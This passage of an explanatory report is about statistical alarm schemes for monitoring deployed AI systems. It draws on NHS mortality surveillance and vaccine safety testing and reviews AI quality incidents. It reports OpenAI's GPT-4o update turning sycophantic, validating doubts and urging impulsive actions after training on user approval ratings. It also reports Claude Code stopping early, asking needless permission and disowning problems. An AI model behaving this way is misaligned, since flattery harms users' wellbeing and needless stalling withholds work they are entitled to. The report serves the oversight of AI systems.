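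It helps to settle these choices before an alarm comes. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a written procedure for its Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS). NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) describes the national rollout of MOSS, which uses a CUSUM to look for a doubling in stillbirths and newborn deaths after full-term pregnancies. If the CUSUM crosses the lower, amber threshold, the maternity unit's leaders must carry out a safety check. Someone from outside the hospital's organisation must also challenge that check if the CUSUM crosses the higher, red threshold. The unit has eight working days to complete the check, get a board executive's approval and share the result with regional officials, even if it finds no problem. Units also rehearse the procedure at least once a year.

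An AI operator's record should include alarms that led to no confirmed problem. Without them, nobody can estimate how many alarms are worth investigating or notice that one deployment keeps producing false ones. The record should also give the dates of the alarm, the confirmation and each action, so that the organisation can see which steps were slow.

### Restarting the statistics

Once staff have repaired a deployment, they should reset its CUSUM or SR statistic to zero. If the violation rate stayed doubled for two weeks after the alarm, the log evidence would climb from 12.6 to about 67. Without a reset, it would then take another two and a half weeks of normal data to fall back below the limit, and a relapse during that time would be hard to notice.

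Under a constant threshold, the limit on the false-alarm rate still holds after these restarts. While nothing changes, the expected value of an SR statistic grows by at most one a day, and each false alarm requires it to reach 292,000. False alarms therefore occur on average at most once in 292,000 deployment-days, or 0.05 times a year for 40 deployments. But with an e-process that has a permanent 5% guarantee, each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. An operator can keep the total below 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first run, 1.25% for the next, and so on.

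Restarting a statistic without an alarm is safe with respect to false alarms, but it discards evidence. If the organisation reset every statistic monthly, a rise to 1.1% in one deployment would add only about 1.5 to the log evidence before each reset, far below the 12.6 required for an alarm.

MOSS resets after a red signal so that it can respond quickly to further deaths. As NHS England's *Annex 3* explains, the reset doesn't mean the problem is solved, and a companion chart of excess deaths does not reset. An AI operator could keep a similar running total beside each restarted statistic.

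### Choosing the baseline after a change

The old baseline still applies after a repair, and at first after a model update, but it causes problems once staff have examined and accepted a different violation rate for the new model. If they accept 1.5% because the product now handles riskier requests, a test for 2% against the old rate of 1% will gain about 0.4 a day in log evidence and raise an alarm roughly every month. If the new model's rate is 0.5%, the same test would miss a later doubling to 1%, because that matches the old baseline.

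The organisation therefore needs a new baseline once it has accepted the change, but a baseline based on a single period can be misleading if that period was lucky. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, give an example from the British government's targets for reducing hospital infections with the bacterium MRSA. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 cases in one year and 23 in the next, and the second year's count became its baseline. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases over the next three years and missed its target each year.

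Repeatedly accepting small rises is another danger. Five updates that each add 0.1 percentage points would take a deployment from 1.0% to 1.5% without any of them looking serious. Spiegelhalter and colleagues offer a partial remedy by comparing each hospital with its own past, with the national population and with a level they call "just tolerable", which is above the average by two standard deviations of the variation between hospitals. For an AI deployment, the "just tolerable" level could be a maximum rate that stays fixed when the baseline changes.

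### Changes that break the guarantee

A threshold of 292,000 keeps the expected number of false alarms at 0.05 for 14,600 deployment-days, or a year of monitoring 40 deployments. If ten new products join halfway through the year, they add 1,825 deployment-days and raise the bound from 5% to about 5.6%. An organisation that expects them can start the year with a threshold of 328,500 instead.

The guarantee fails if an analyst adds a series because its past data look bad and then counts those data as evidence. The evidence for a new series has to start at zero on the day it joins. Those earlier data can justify an investigation, but not an alarm under the fleet's error limit.

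An operator who permanently removes a series after a declaration won't see whether the deployment relapses or learn whether the declaration was false. Removal also leaves a list of past declarations, which the FDR guarantee doesn't cover. Dandapanthula and Ramdas mention a 2023 method by Chen and Li that permanently removes declared series, but it controls a different quantity, the expected share of changed series among those still under observation.

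Repaired deployments should stay in the family, but their statistics should restart. If their old evidence stayed in the ranking under e-d-BH, nine repaired deployments with high leftover scores would lower the score a tenth needs to get onto the list from 292,000 to 29,200, even though those nine had returned to normal.

Changing a threshold after a bad week can be just as harmful. Suppose a deployment's statistic stands at 60,000 and a manager lowers the limit from 292,000 to 50,000. If managers would do this whenever a chart looked bad, the effective limit is 50,000 all year, and the bound on the probability of a false alarm rises from 5% to 29%. Raising the limit after several false alarms doesn't break the guarantee, but raising it to a million delays detection of a rise to 1.1% by about 25 days. Scheduled reviews are safer, provided that a lower limit applies only to statistics that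 restart at zero that day and the organisation counts the extra false-alarm risk against its budget.

### When series enter and leave

Lee, Chen and Li designed a method called SHEREF for networks in which sensors can drop out and others can join. They present it in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*. With a fixed set of series, the basic rule divides each SR statistic by the number of days elapsed and then ranks the results as e-d-BH does. With K series on day t, the operator declares the top r if each of their SR statistics reaches

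K × t ÷ (α × r).

On day 90, with 40 deployments and an FDR limit of 5%, ten deployments together need 7,200 each under SHEREF, compared with 29,200 each under e-d-BH with a one-year budget. SHEREF is therefore more sensitive early in the year. The two rules have the same thresholds on day 365, and after two years SHEREF's are twice as high.

For a deployment that joined 30 days ago, the operator can start the statistic on the joining date and divide it by 30. Changes in membership are harder, because the FDR bound depends on the average of these scaled values across the family. Suppose a family has one series, whose scaled value is equally likely to be 2 or 0, and the organisation adds nine series with scaled values of about 1 only when it is 0. The average is then 2 half the time and about 0.9 the other half, so its expected value is 1.45 instead of 1, and a 5% FDR limit rises to 7.25%.

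A rule for fleets that change over time therefore needs assumptions about which series join. A similar problem arises if the organisation retires its quietest deployments and recalculates the limits for a smaller family. A simple precaution is to choose launch dates without looking at the monitoring results and to keep counting retired deployments in K.

SHEREF's 5% limit also covers only dates chosen in advance, not the day of the first declaration. In an unchanged fleet, the average wait for that declaration is infinite. A declaration on day t requires the SR statistics to average at least t/0.05, or 20 times the days elapsed. If the average wait were finite, the expected value of the statistics at that moment could be no larger than the expected number of days elapsed, which contradicts this requirement.

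An infinite average wait sounds reassuring, but it is compatible with a considerable chance of an early false alarm. A standard inequality puts the bound for the first year at

5% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/365),

or about 32%, compared with 5% for e-d-BH with its constant limits. For alarms that can lead to action on any day, constant thresholds are therefore the better choice.

### Nearly 200,000 hospital charts

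Hospital monitoring in England is a practical example of a much larger family of tests. In 2007 the national healthcare regulator began testing death rates for about 1,200 groups of patients at about 160 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. This gave almost 200,000 possible CUSUMs, although analysts merged some groups with few patients. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) took over the work in 2009.

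Spiegelhalter and colleagues rejected family-wise error control for this system. They expected some hospitals to have real problems, so they cared more about the share of alerts that were false than about the chance of even one false alert. In their experience, keeping that share below 10% usually led to a p-value threshold near 0.001. They fixed the threshold there because one that adapts to the data was hard to justify to a general audience. They also allowed for differences between hospitals that chance couldn't explain. Before estimating those differences, they pulled the most extreme scores towards the rest, so that failing hospitals wouldn't widen the limits meant to detect them.

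The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff first checked whether an alert could be due to record-keeping or an unusual mix of patients. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, they pursued 42 with the trust concerned. In 2009–10, about 30% of the mortality alerts that the CQC handled led to an improvement plan.

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) gives more detailed results from a parallel system at Imperial College London, which used monthly CUSUMs for 122 diagnoses and procedures. Each had a threshold that gave a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months. Across 154 trusts, that would mean about 19 false alarms a year if every combination of trust and diagnosis or procedure had enough patients and the model of expected deaths was correct. The system generated 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, or about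 90 a year, so chance probably explains only a minority of them.

Imperial sent 654 of these alerts to trusts and withheld the rest, mainly because they involved few deaths or repeated a recent alert. Cecil and colleagues followed 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013, of which the CQC pursued 154. In 69% of the pursued cases, trusts found care they could improve, and in 25% they thought failings might have affected patients. Half the cases involved errors in how the hospital coded its records, often alongside problems with care.

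The 69% probably overstates how well the alerts picked out poor care, because reviewers might find something to improve at almost any hospital and the study didn't review trusts without alerts for comparison. The regulator's separate programme for choosing which hospitals to inspect did include a comparison. It combined more than 1,700 data items, inspected the 10% of trusts that looked most at risk and added a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors found that trusts had wrongly declared compliance with a standard in 26% of the checks at high-risk trusts. The rate was 13% in the random sample, so the data helped target inspections but missed many problems.

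Not every later tool had that advantage. UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals* describes research which found that a later CQC screening system couldn't accurately predict what inspectors would find, and the CQC redesigned it. An AI organisation could copy the random inspections by choosing a few deployments that had raised no alarm each quarter and auditing them fully.

Most of the delay in the Imperial system came after detection. The median time from crossing the threshold to sending a letter was 15 weeks, and investigations that reviewed patients' notes took a median of 364 days. An AI operator that detects a fleet-wide rise in five days could lose the benefit of early detection if its follow-up is similarly slow.

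Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust shows how harmful such delays can be. It had been triggering alerts in both systems since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed them on how it coded its records. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths, especially among emergency patients. Coding errors were common, so the trust's explanation was plausible, but it needed an independent check and a deadline. An AI team's claim that its grader caused an alarm needs both too.

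NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) continues national monitoring of hospital deaths, comparing actual with expected deaths at each trust for 2025. The thresholds of MOSS, a newer sequential system, illustrate a common confusion. NHS England's *Annex 4* gives the amber and red thresholds average run lengths of 20 and 100, and equates these with false-positive rates of 5% and 1%. If each step is a month, as on NHS England's example chart, a unit with a normal death rate would get a false amber signal after only 20 months on average.

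The chance that an amber signal is real depends on how often death rates really double, so it is not necessarily the 95% that NHS England's guidance states. If 100 units produced about five false signals a month and one real one, only one signal in six would be real. The run length also weakens NHS England's argument that MOSS would have detected signals at units later known to have problems, because a normal unit would have roughly an 80% chance of at least one amber signal over three years.

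### Repeated tests of new vaccines

Vaccine programmes test for harm while people are still receiving a new product. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which analyses health records from several organisations, came to use weekly sequential tests. In an early trial of its system, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had led researchers to expect the opposite. They found strong trends over time in the recorded seizure rates, most likely because data collection had improved. A new grader can cause the same kind of measurement fault in AI monitoring.

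The Datalink's researchers developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), now a standard method. It compares the number of adverse events, c, with the number expected from past rates, μ. When c is larger than μ, the log evidence for an increased risk is

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

With 20 events against an expected 10, the log-likelihood ratio is 3.9, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 48. The test uses whichever size of increase fits the data best, so analysts don't have to specify one beforehand. This makes the ratio too large to be a valid e-value, so a threshold of 20 would not guarantee a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm. Analysts instead calculate the threshold for a planned amount of surveillance. They can also decide in advance how much of the error budget to use as information accumulates, as *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy*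 describes.

A signal from MaxSPRT is only a reason to look further. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* reports monthly tests of 15 health outcomes in US children. The researchers corrected the historical rates for late insurance claims, but treated the comparison as rapid screening because it had limited control for other differences between the groups. Confirming a signal normally requires a separate study with a better comparison group.

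Many programmes don't do that study. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 review, examined 18 vaccine studies that used rapid repeated analysis. Eleven used some form of MaxSPRT, and ten ran their tests weekly. Six included a more rigorous evaluation afterwards. The other 12 aimed only to detect signals, so their results can't show how many signals reflected real harm.

The method is still in use. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, published in April 2026, applied it monthly and ran additional analyses whenever an outcome crossed the threshold. A current study of the RSV vaccine Abrysvo in pregnancy also uses it, combining rapid testing with a later cohort study. For AI systems, the equivalent of the cohort study is a fresh sample or a randomised rollback.

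### Who can see enough series

A company can pool evidence only across deployments it can observe. If 40 companies each run one deployment of the same hosted model, each company sees only its own deployment and would take about 180 days to detect a rise to 1.1%, compared with about five days for the pooled test. The model's provider may see all the traffic, but it often can't read business customers' conversations and may not know what filters they have added. A decline across several providers, for instance from shared serving software, is even harder for any one company to notice.

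*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related gap for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It distinguishes AI agents under a single organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. As agents interact across these boundaries, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach, and remedies increasingly depend on shared frameworks and public infrastructure. It identifies gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but doesn't recommend particular policies. It studies interaction between agents, so it supports the case for shared monitoring only indirectly.

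Without sharing any conversations, each company could send one likelihood ratio a day, calculated against its own baseline, to a body that combines them. Anyone who knows the sample size and the two rates can work out the number of violations from the ratio, so competitors would probably want a trusted third party to receive it. The five-day estimate depends on the deployments being independent. If companies could withhold their worst days, the combined test might miss the decline altogether.

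The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. They must also report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, to national authorities, generally within 15 days. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, also generally within 15 days. A rise in ordinary violations from 1.0% to 1.1% at any one company would seldom qualify as a reportable incident under either law, and neither law sets up a common data series to which companies must contribute.

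English maternity care has such a series. According to NHS England's *Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS)*, the Health and Social Care Act 2012 requires every trust with a maternity or neonatal unit to supply data for MOSS in a specified form, and NHS England updates the charts daily. Because supplying the data is compulsory, a hospital can't leave the scheme when its results get worse.

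## Would such a scheme have caught known AI degradations earlier?

Companies rarely publish enough about a decline in their AI systems for outsiders to work out when a statistical test would have detected it. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so in a few cases. Most were failures of quality, in which the models gave garbled, forgetful or less capable answers but neither company reported more rule-breaking. One, OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, also raised safety concerns. Such episodes continue. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, lists three affected parts of the company's API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

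The alarm dates in this section are estimates, because the alarms never happened. Neither company published daily failure counts, so the estimates use the example fleet's normal failure rate of 1% and its 1,000 graded conversations a day in each series. A failure is any reply that a grader would mark as broken, whether or not it is unsafe. Unless stated otherwise, the estimates also assume a perfect grader, an exactly known baseline and independent series, and they use the first-order delay formula.

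### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own services by 16 September |
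| Unlikely words or characters got a high probability, such as Thai script in an English reply | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug could discard the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and was less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults didn't affect either platform.

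Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups of users, but the evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

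Users began complaining in early August, but at first their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. A scheme based on graded samples would therefore need permission for software to grade a random share of ordinary traffic, which Anthropic may not have had.

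### How dilution hides a fault

If a share f of requests fails k times as often as usual, the overall failure rate rises by

f × (k − 1).

If 0.8% of requests fail ten times as often, the overall failure rate rises by 0.008 × 9, or 7.2%, so a normal rate of 1% becomes 1.072%. Anthropic didn't publish how much more often misrouted requests failed, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Share of requests affected | Rise if they fail twice as often | Ten times as often | Fifty times as often |
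|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (Bedrock at its peak) | 0.2% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 from 5 August) | 0.8% | 7.2% | 39% |
| 16% (worst hour, 31 August) | 16% | 144% | 784% |

Dilution reduces the evidence by more than it reduces the rise in the failure rate, because the evidence for a small rise grows with roughly the square of its size. If misrouted requests fail ten times as often as others, a day with 16% of requests misrouted provides nearly 300 times as much log evidence as a day with 0.8% misrouted, although it affects only 20 times as many requests.

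The average also hides how unevenly the misrouting affected users. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A metric that counted affected users would have looked far worse than one that counted affected requests.

### When an alarm might have come

Under the ten-times assumption, a single series for Sonnet 4 would have a failure rate of 1.072%. Log evidence would grow by only 0.026 a day, so the evidence would take about 16 months to reach the threshold of 292,000 that a family of 40 requires. The load-balancing change came after 24 days. To raise an alarm by then, the organisation would have had to grade about 20,000 Sonnet 4 conversations a day instead of 1,000.

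Pooling provides a sample of that size. Suppose the organisation divided Sonnet 4 traffic on its own API into 40 series, by product or region, and the fault affected them all equally. The pooled test designed for a rise to 1.1% would then raise an alarm after about 10 days, around 15 August, about two weeks before users' complaints jumped.

That result depends heavily on the assumptions. A correlation of 0.05 between the daily counts lengthens the delay to about 30 days. Allowing for error in a two-week baseline, as the safer version of the pooled test does, lengthens it to about 36 days. In either case, the alarm would have come only after the load-balancing change, when Anthropic was already investigating. Adding Bedrock and Vertex series to the pool would have delayed the alarm further, since the rise was tiny on Bedrock and practically zero on Vertex.

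After 29 August the fault would have been much easier to detect. If the misrouted share averaged 8% over the following days, half its worst hourly value, the failure rate would have been about 1.7%. The pooled test would have raised an alarm on the first full day of data, even with the allowance for baseline error. A single series would have taken six or seven days, by which time the fix had begun. At that stage, a pooled alarm would have helped mostly by providing a firm date, which staff could have used to identify the load-balancing change a few days sooner.

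A better choice of series might have helped more than pooling. Suppose the organisation recorded which type of server answered each request and kept a separate series for short requests answered by long-input servers. Only eight of the 1,000 graded conversations a day would fall into it, but their failure rate would be 10% instead of 1%. Under the ordinary corrected threshold, they would raise an alarm in about 11 days, compared with 16 months for all 1,000 together. In practice nobody would need to grade them, because short requests shouldn't have reached those servers and counting them would have revealed the fault. This assumes someone thought of the series before the fault occurred.

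The fault that put foreign characters into replies also had a distinctive sign, which software can search for in every reply without a grader. If a deployment with a million replies a day normally has 10 such cases a day and the number rises to 50, one day of data provides about 40 units of log evidence, more than three times the corrected threshold. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

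A general quality metric has little time to detect a brief fault. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an Anthropic notice that dated the Opus 4.1 problem from 17:30 on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. With 1,000 graded conversations a day, a corrected test would have raised an alarm before the fault ended only if the fault had more than doubled the failure rate.

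Anthropic said afterwards that it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. That would produce the kind of time series this scheme needs, though Anthropic didn't describe how it would set thresholds across them.

### Three Claude Code changes on different dates

The quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, declined again in spring 2026. This time the causes were changes to the product around the model, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Cowork. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of them. The last column of the table is an inference from how each change worked.

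| Change | Dates | Models | Series likely to move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Amount of reasoning per reply |
| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Cache misses in resumed sessions |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Words per reply, then coding scores |

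The first change was deliberate. Anthropic's own tests had found that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence but made waits much shorter. An alarm would have confirmed a loss that the company had already accepted. Anthropic lacked a good measure of how much users would mind it.

The second was a true bug. It passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Suppose 5% of graded conversations came from sessions that had been idle, and the failure rate in those conversations tripled. The overall rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.1%. Detecting that rise with a single corrected series would take about 257 days. A separate series for idle sessions would take about 19 days, longer than the 15 days the bug lasted.

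However, the bug also had a side effect that could be detected without grading answers. Each time it deleted old reasoning, the service could not reuse its cached work and had to process the conversation again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A daily count of cache misses in resumed sessions covers all traffic rather than a sample, so it would probably have jumped on the first day. The jump would have shown that something had changed in those sessions, but not that answers had become worse.

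Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the length limit. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the missed problems partly to the narrow initial testing and partly to staff using different builds from the public. It also cites a user's observation that people notice a drop while working with the tool, but in an automated pipeline a drop can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

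Outsiders were already trying to measure such drops. One public tracker, discussed in a Hacker News thread from early 2026 (copied on frontpage), tested Claude Code on coding tasks every day and marked a daily change as significant only if it exceeded 14 percentage points. A co-author on the SWE-bench coding benchmark said the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

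If the normal success rate is 50%, runs are independent and the rate falls by 3 percentage points, a test using the single-series threshold of 7,300 takes about 100 days to detect the fall with 50 runs a day. With 1,500 runs a day, it takes between three and four days, just within the period when the length limit was in force.

### What one user's logs recorded

benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which InfoQ credits to Stella Laurenzo. One of its measures is the number of files that Claude reads for each edit it makes. A fall suggests that Claude is changing code without first studying it.

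| Week beginning | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 |
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

A continuous test on this series might well have raised an alarm in February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes, but that doesn't mean it would have predicted them. The data begin on 30 January, so the very high first value comes from three days at most. The user also moved from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more across many projects, and API requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Different work can change how many files an agent needs to read.

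A second series looks more dramatic but has no real baseline. It comes from a script that caught Claude stopping early, asking unnecessary permission or disowning a problem. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it because of that behaviour and added phrases to it after particular incidents.

Claude itself wrote the analysis, in which it attributed the decline to reduced reasoning and linked it to a setting that hid the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting affected only the display, not the amount of reasoning. The logs still provide a useful list of measures that are easy to track. To tell a product fault from one person's change of habits, Anthropic would need the same measures from many users, with a baseline recorded before anyone complained.

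### Can a pooled test cope with staggered changes?

Several pooled tests are designed to detect changes that begin at the same time, but the first two Claude Code changes began 22 days apart and affected different sessions. To estimate how this affects detection, suppose 40 series track Claude Code's failure rate, split by model, product and session type, and each change raises the rate from 1.0% to 1.1% in a different set of 10 series.

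The product of all 40 likelihood ratios would probably never raise an alarm, because too few series change. It would do no better if all 20 changed on the same day.

Xie and Siegmund's mixture, which limits how much a normal series can subtract, copes better. With an assumed fraction of 25% and the same approximation used earlier for its delays, it gives these estimates:

| Pattern of changes | Estimated alarm |
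|---|---|
| All 20 series change on 4 March | 22 March |
| 10 change on 4 March and 10 on 26 March | About 5 April |
| Only the first 10 change | None before the reversal on 7 April |

Staggering therefore delays detection by about two weeks compared with a simultaneous change, but the mixture still detects the change. The second group's evidence pushes the total over a threshold that the first group alone would not have reached in time.

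An alarm on 5 April would still have come about a month after Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, although it couldn't at first distinguish them from ordinary feedback. Ten times as many graded conversations would have cut the delay for the first group alone from 40 days to four, moving the alarm to around 8 March. If the length limit of 16 April raised the rate to 1.1% in all 40 series, the pooled product would have needed about 4.5 days at the original sample size, slightly longer than the change lasted.

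None of the three faults was active between 10 and 16 April, so a cumulative statistic that hadn't yet raised an alarm would have lost evidence. A cumulative test is better suited to a lasting decline than to a series of short ones, even if users experience the series as a single bad month.

### A harmful behaviour that no metric covered

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tried to please users by validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including emotional over-reliance and risks to mental health. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using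 ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the update in a randomised trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related behaviour, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made them part of that process. It trusted the trial and released the update.

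No statistical correction could have helped with this, because no series measured sycophancy. A threshold of 7,300 or 292,000 only sets how much evidence an alarm needs. Pooling 40 approval ratings would only have made it clearer that users approved. The training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward, and OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A test for falling approval would not have raised an alarm, and staff might well have read an alarm for rising approval as good news.

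With a suitable metric, the scheme would have detected the change easily, but no sooner than OpenAI's staff did. Suppose a grader could recognise sycophantic replies and the update doubled their rate from 1% to 2%. One corrected series with 1,000 conversations a day would have raised an alarm about three days after the release, around 28 April. OpenAI's staff had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

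The scheme would have helped more before the release than after it. If OpenAI had graded 10,000 conversations from each arm of its randomised trial, the same doubling would have meant about 200 sycophantic replies from the new version and 100 from the old one, a gap of nearly six standard deviations. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when trial results look good.

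That covers sycophancy, but the next failure may be one that nobody has defined. The best protection against it is open-ended reading, either by expert testers or through an audit like the one Williams and colleagues ran on GPT-5.4 to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. Once this reading finds a problem, the organisation can define a metric for it and start a baseline.

### Tracking 189 endpoints from outside

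Outside researchers can't see a provider's traffic, but they can check for changes in the models it serves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints run by 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely next tokens. These fluctuate between identical requests but normally stay around a stable average.

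Every hour, the software compared the last 24 readings with the 24 before them and calculated the average gap between the tokens' log probabilities. It flagged a change when this gap exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The first condition filters out small shifts, and the second prevents an erratic endpoint from producing constant alarms.

The software flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or about 0.86 per monitored endpoint per year. Hourly tests would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods in the study. In controlled tests on small open models, log probabilities revealed changes as small as a single step of further training.

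It is unknown how many of the 37 were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers chose the flagging rule because they had no confirmed changes to test against, and they state no error rate for it.

The 12-standard-deviation rule doesn't provide family-wise error control. It would be extremely strict if the gaps followed a bell curve, but without an assumption about the distribution, the chance of a value exceeding its mean by that much could be as high as 1 in 145. Over the study's roughly 375,000 hourly tests, that would allow more than 2,500 false alarms. The true number must be far smaller, since there were only 37 flags.

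The study also doesn't establish whether changes tended to cluster in time, because Chauvin and colleagues plotted the dates but didn't report a test. Two of the 37 changes, both in Mistral models, appeared on the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, which is good evidence of a shared cause. Matching dates alone would be weaker evidence, because if 37 unrelated changes fell at random over four months, about five pairs would share a date.

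A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), has slightly better confirmation of the changes it detected. Its method needs only the model's output text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the model alters which one is more likely. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

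Two others affected the same DeepSeek model at two different hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had recently redirected that model to a newer version, and the researchers suggest that the other hosts may have done something similar. This is the closest either study comes to showing a shared change across providers. The rule for a lasting change required at least four days of readings before and after the change, so it could identify one only after several days.

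These trackers would have been poor protection against the incidents at Anthropic. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a set of 24 hourly readings has about an 18% chance of including at least one from the wrong servers. One such reading would have to differ by 24 units of log probability to move the average by 1.0. The three Claude Code changes didn't touch the API, so a tracker that queried it would not have detected them. OpenAI already knew that GPT-4o had changed, and a tracker could at most have detected that change.

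### The nearest published tests

No one seems to have published a trial of error-controlled monitoring for safety metrics across many deployed AI systems. The closest work tests parts of the idea in simpler settings.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) is the closest to such a scheme in structure. In one experiment, a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions at eight separate nodes, and a monitor tested for harmful changes within a fixed false-alarm budget. It raised an alarm within 5,000 queries in every harmful case and in none of the cases without drift. It also detected changes about as often as a CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts test that had been given the true new error rate, except when the change was close to the largest one the monitor was set to tolerate. But the metric was answer quality on a benchmark, and the researchers created the changes themselves.

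*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) covers the filters between a model and its users, and warns that a filter's accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% without an error message. It also identifies a fault specific to filters that reason before answering, which can run out of tokens before giving a safety score. Missing scores are easy to count, and the count would be a good metric to monitor for a filter shared across a fleet. The experiments mostly compared harmful prompts with a harmless reference set, so an alarm could reflect the greater share of harmful prompts rather than a less accurate filter.

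*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) controls errors at a smaller scale, monitoring single conversations and chains of reasoning. It measures how many unsafe ones a rule catches and how far each has gone before the alarm, but not whether unsafe conversations become more common over months or across products.

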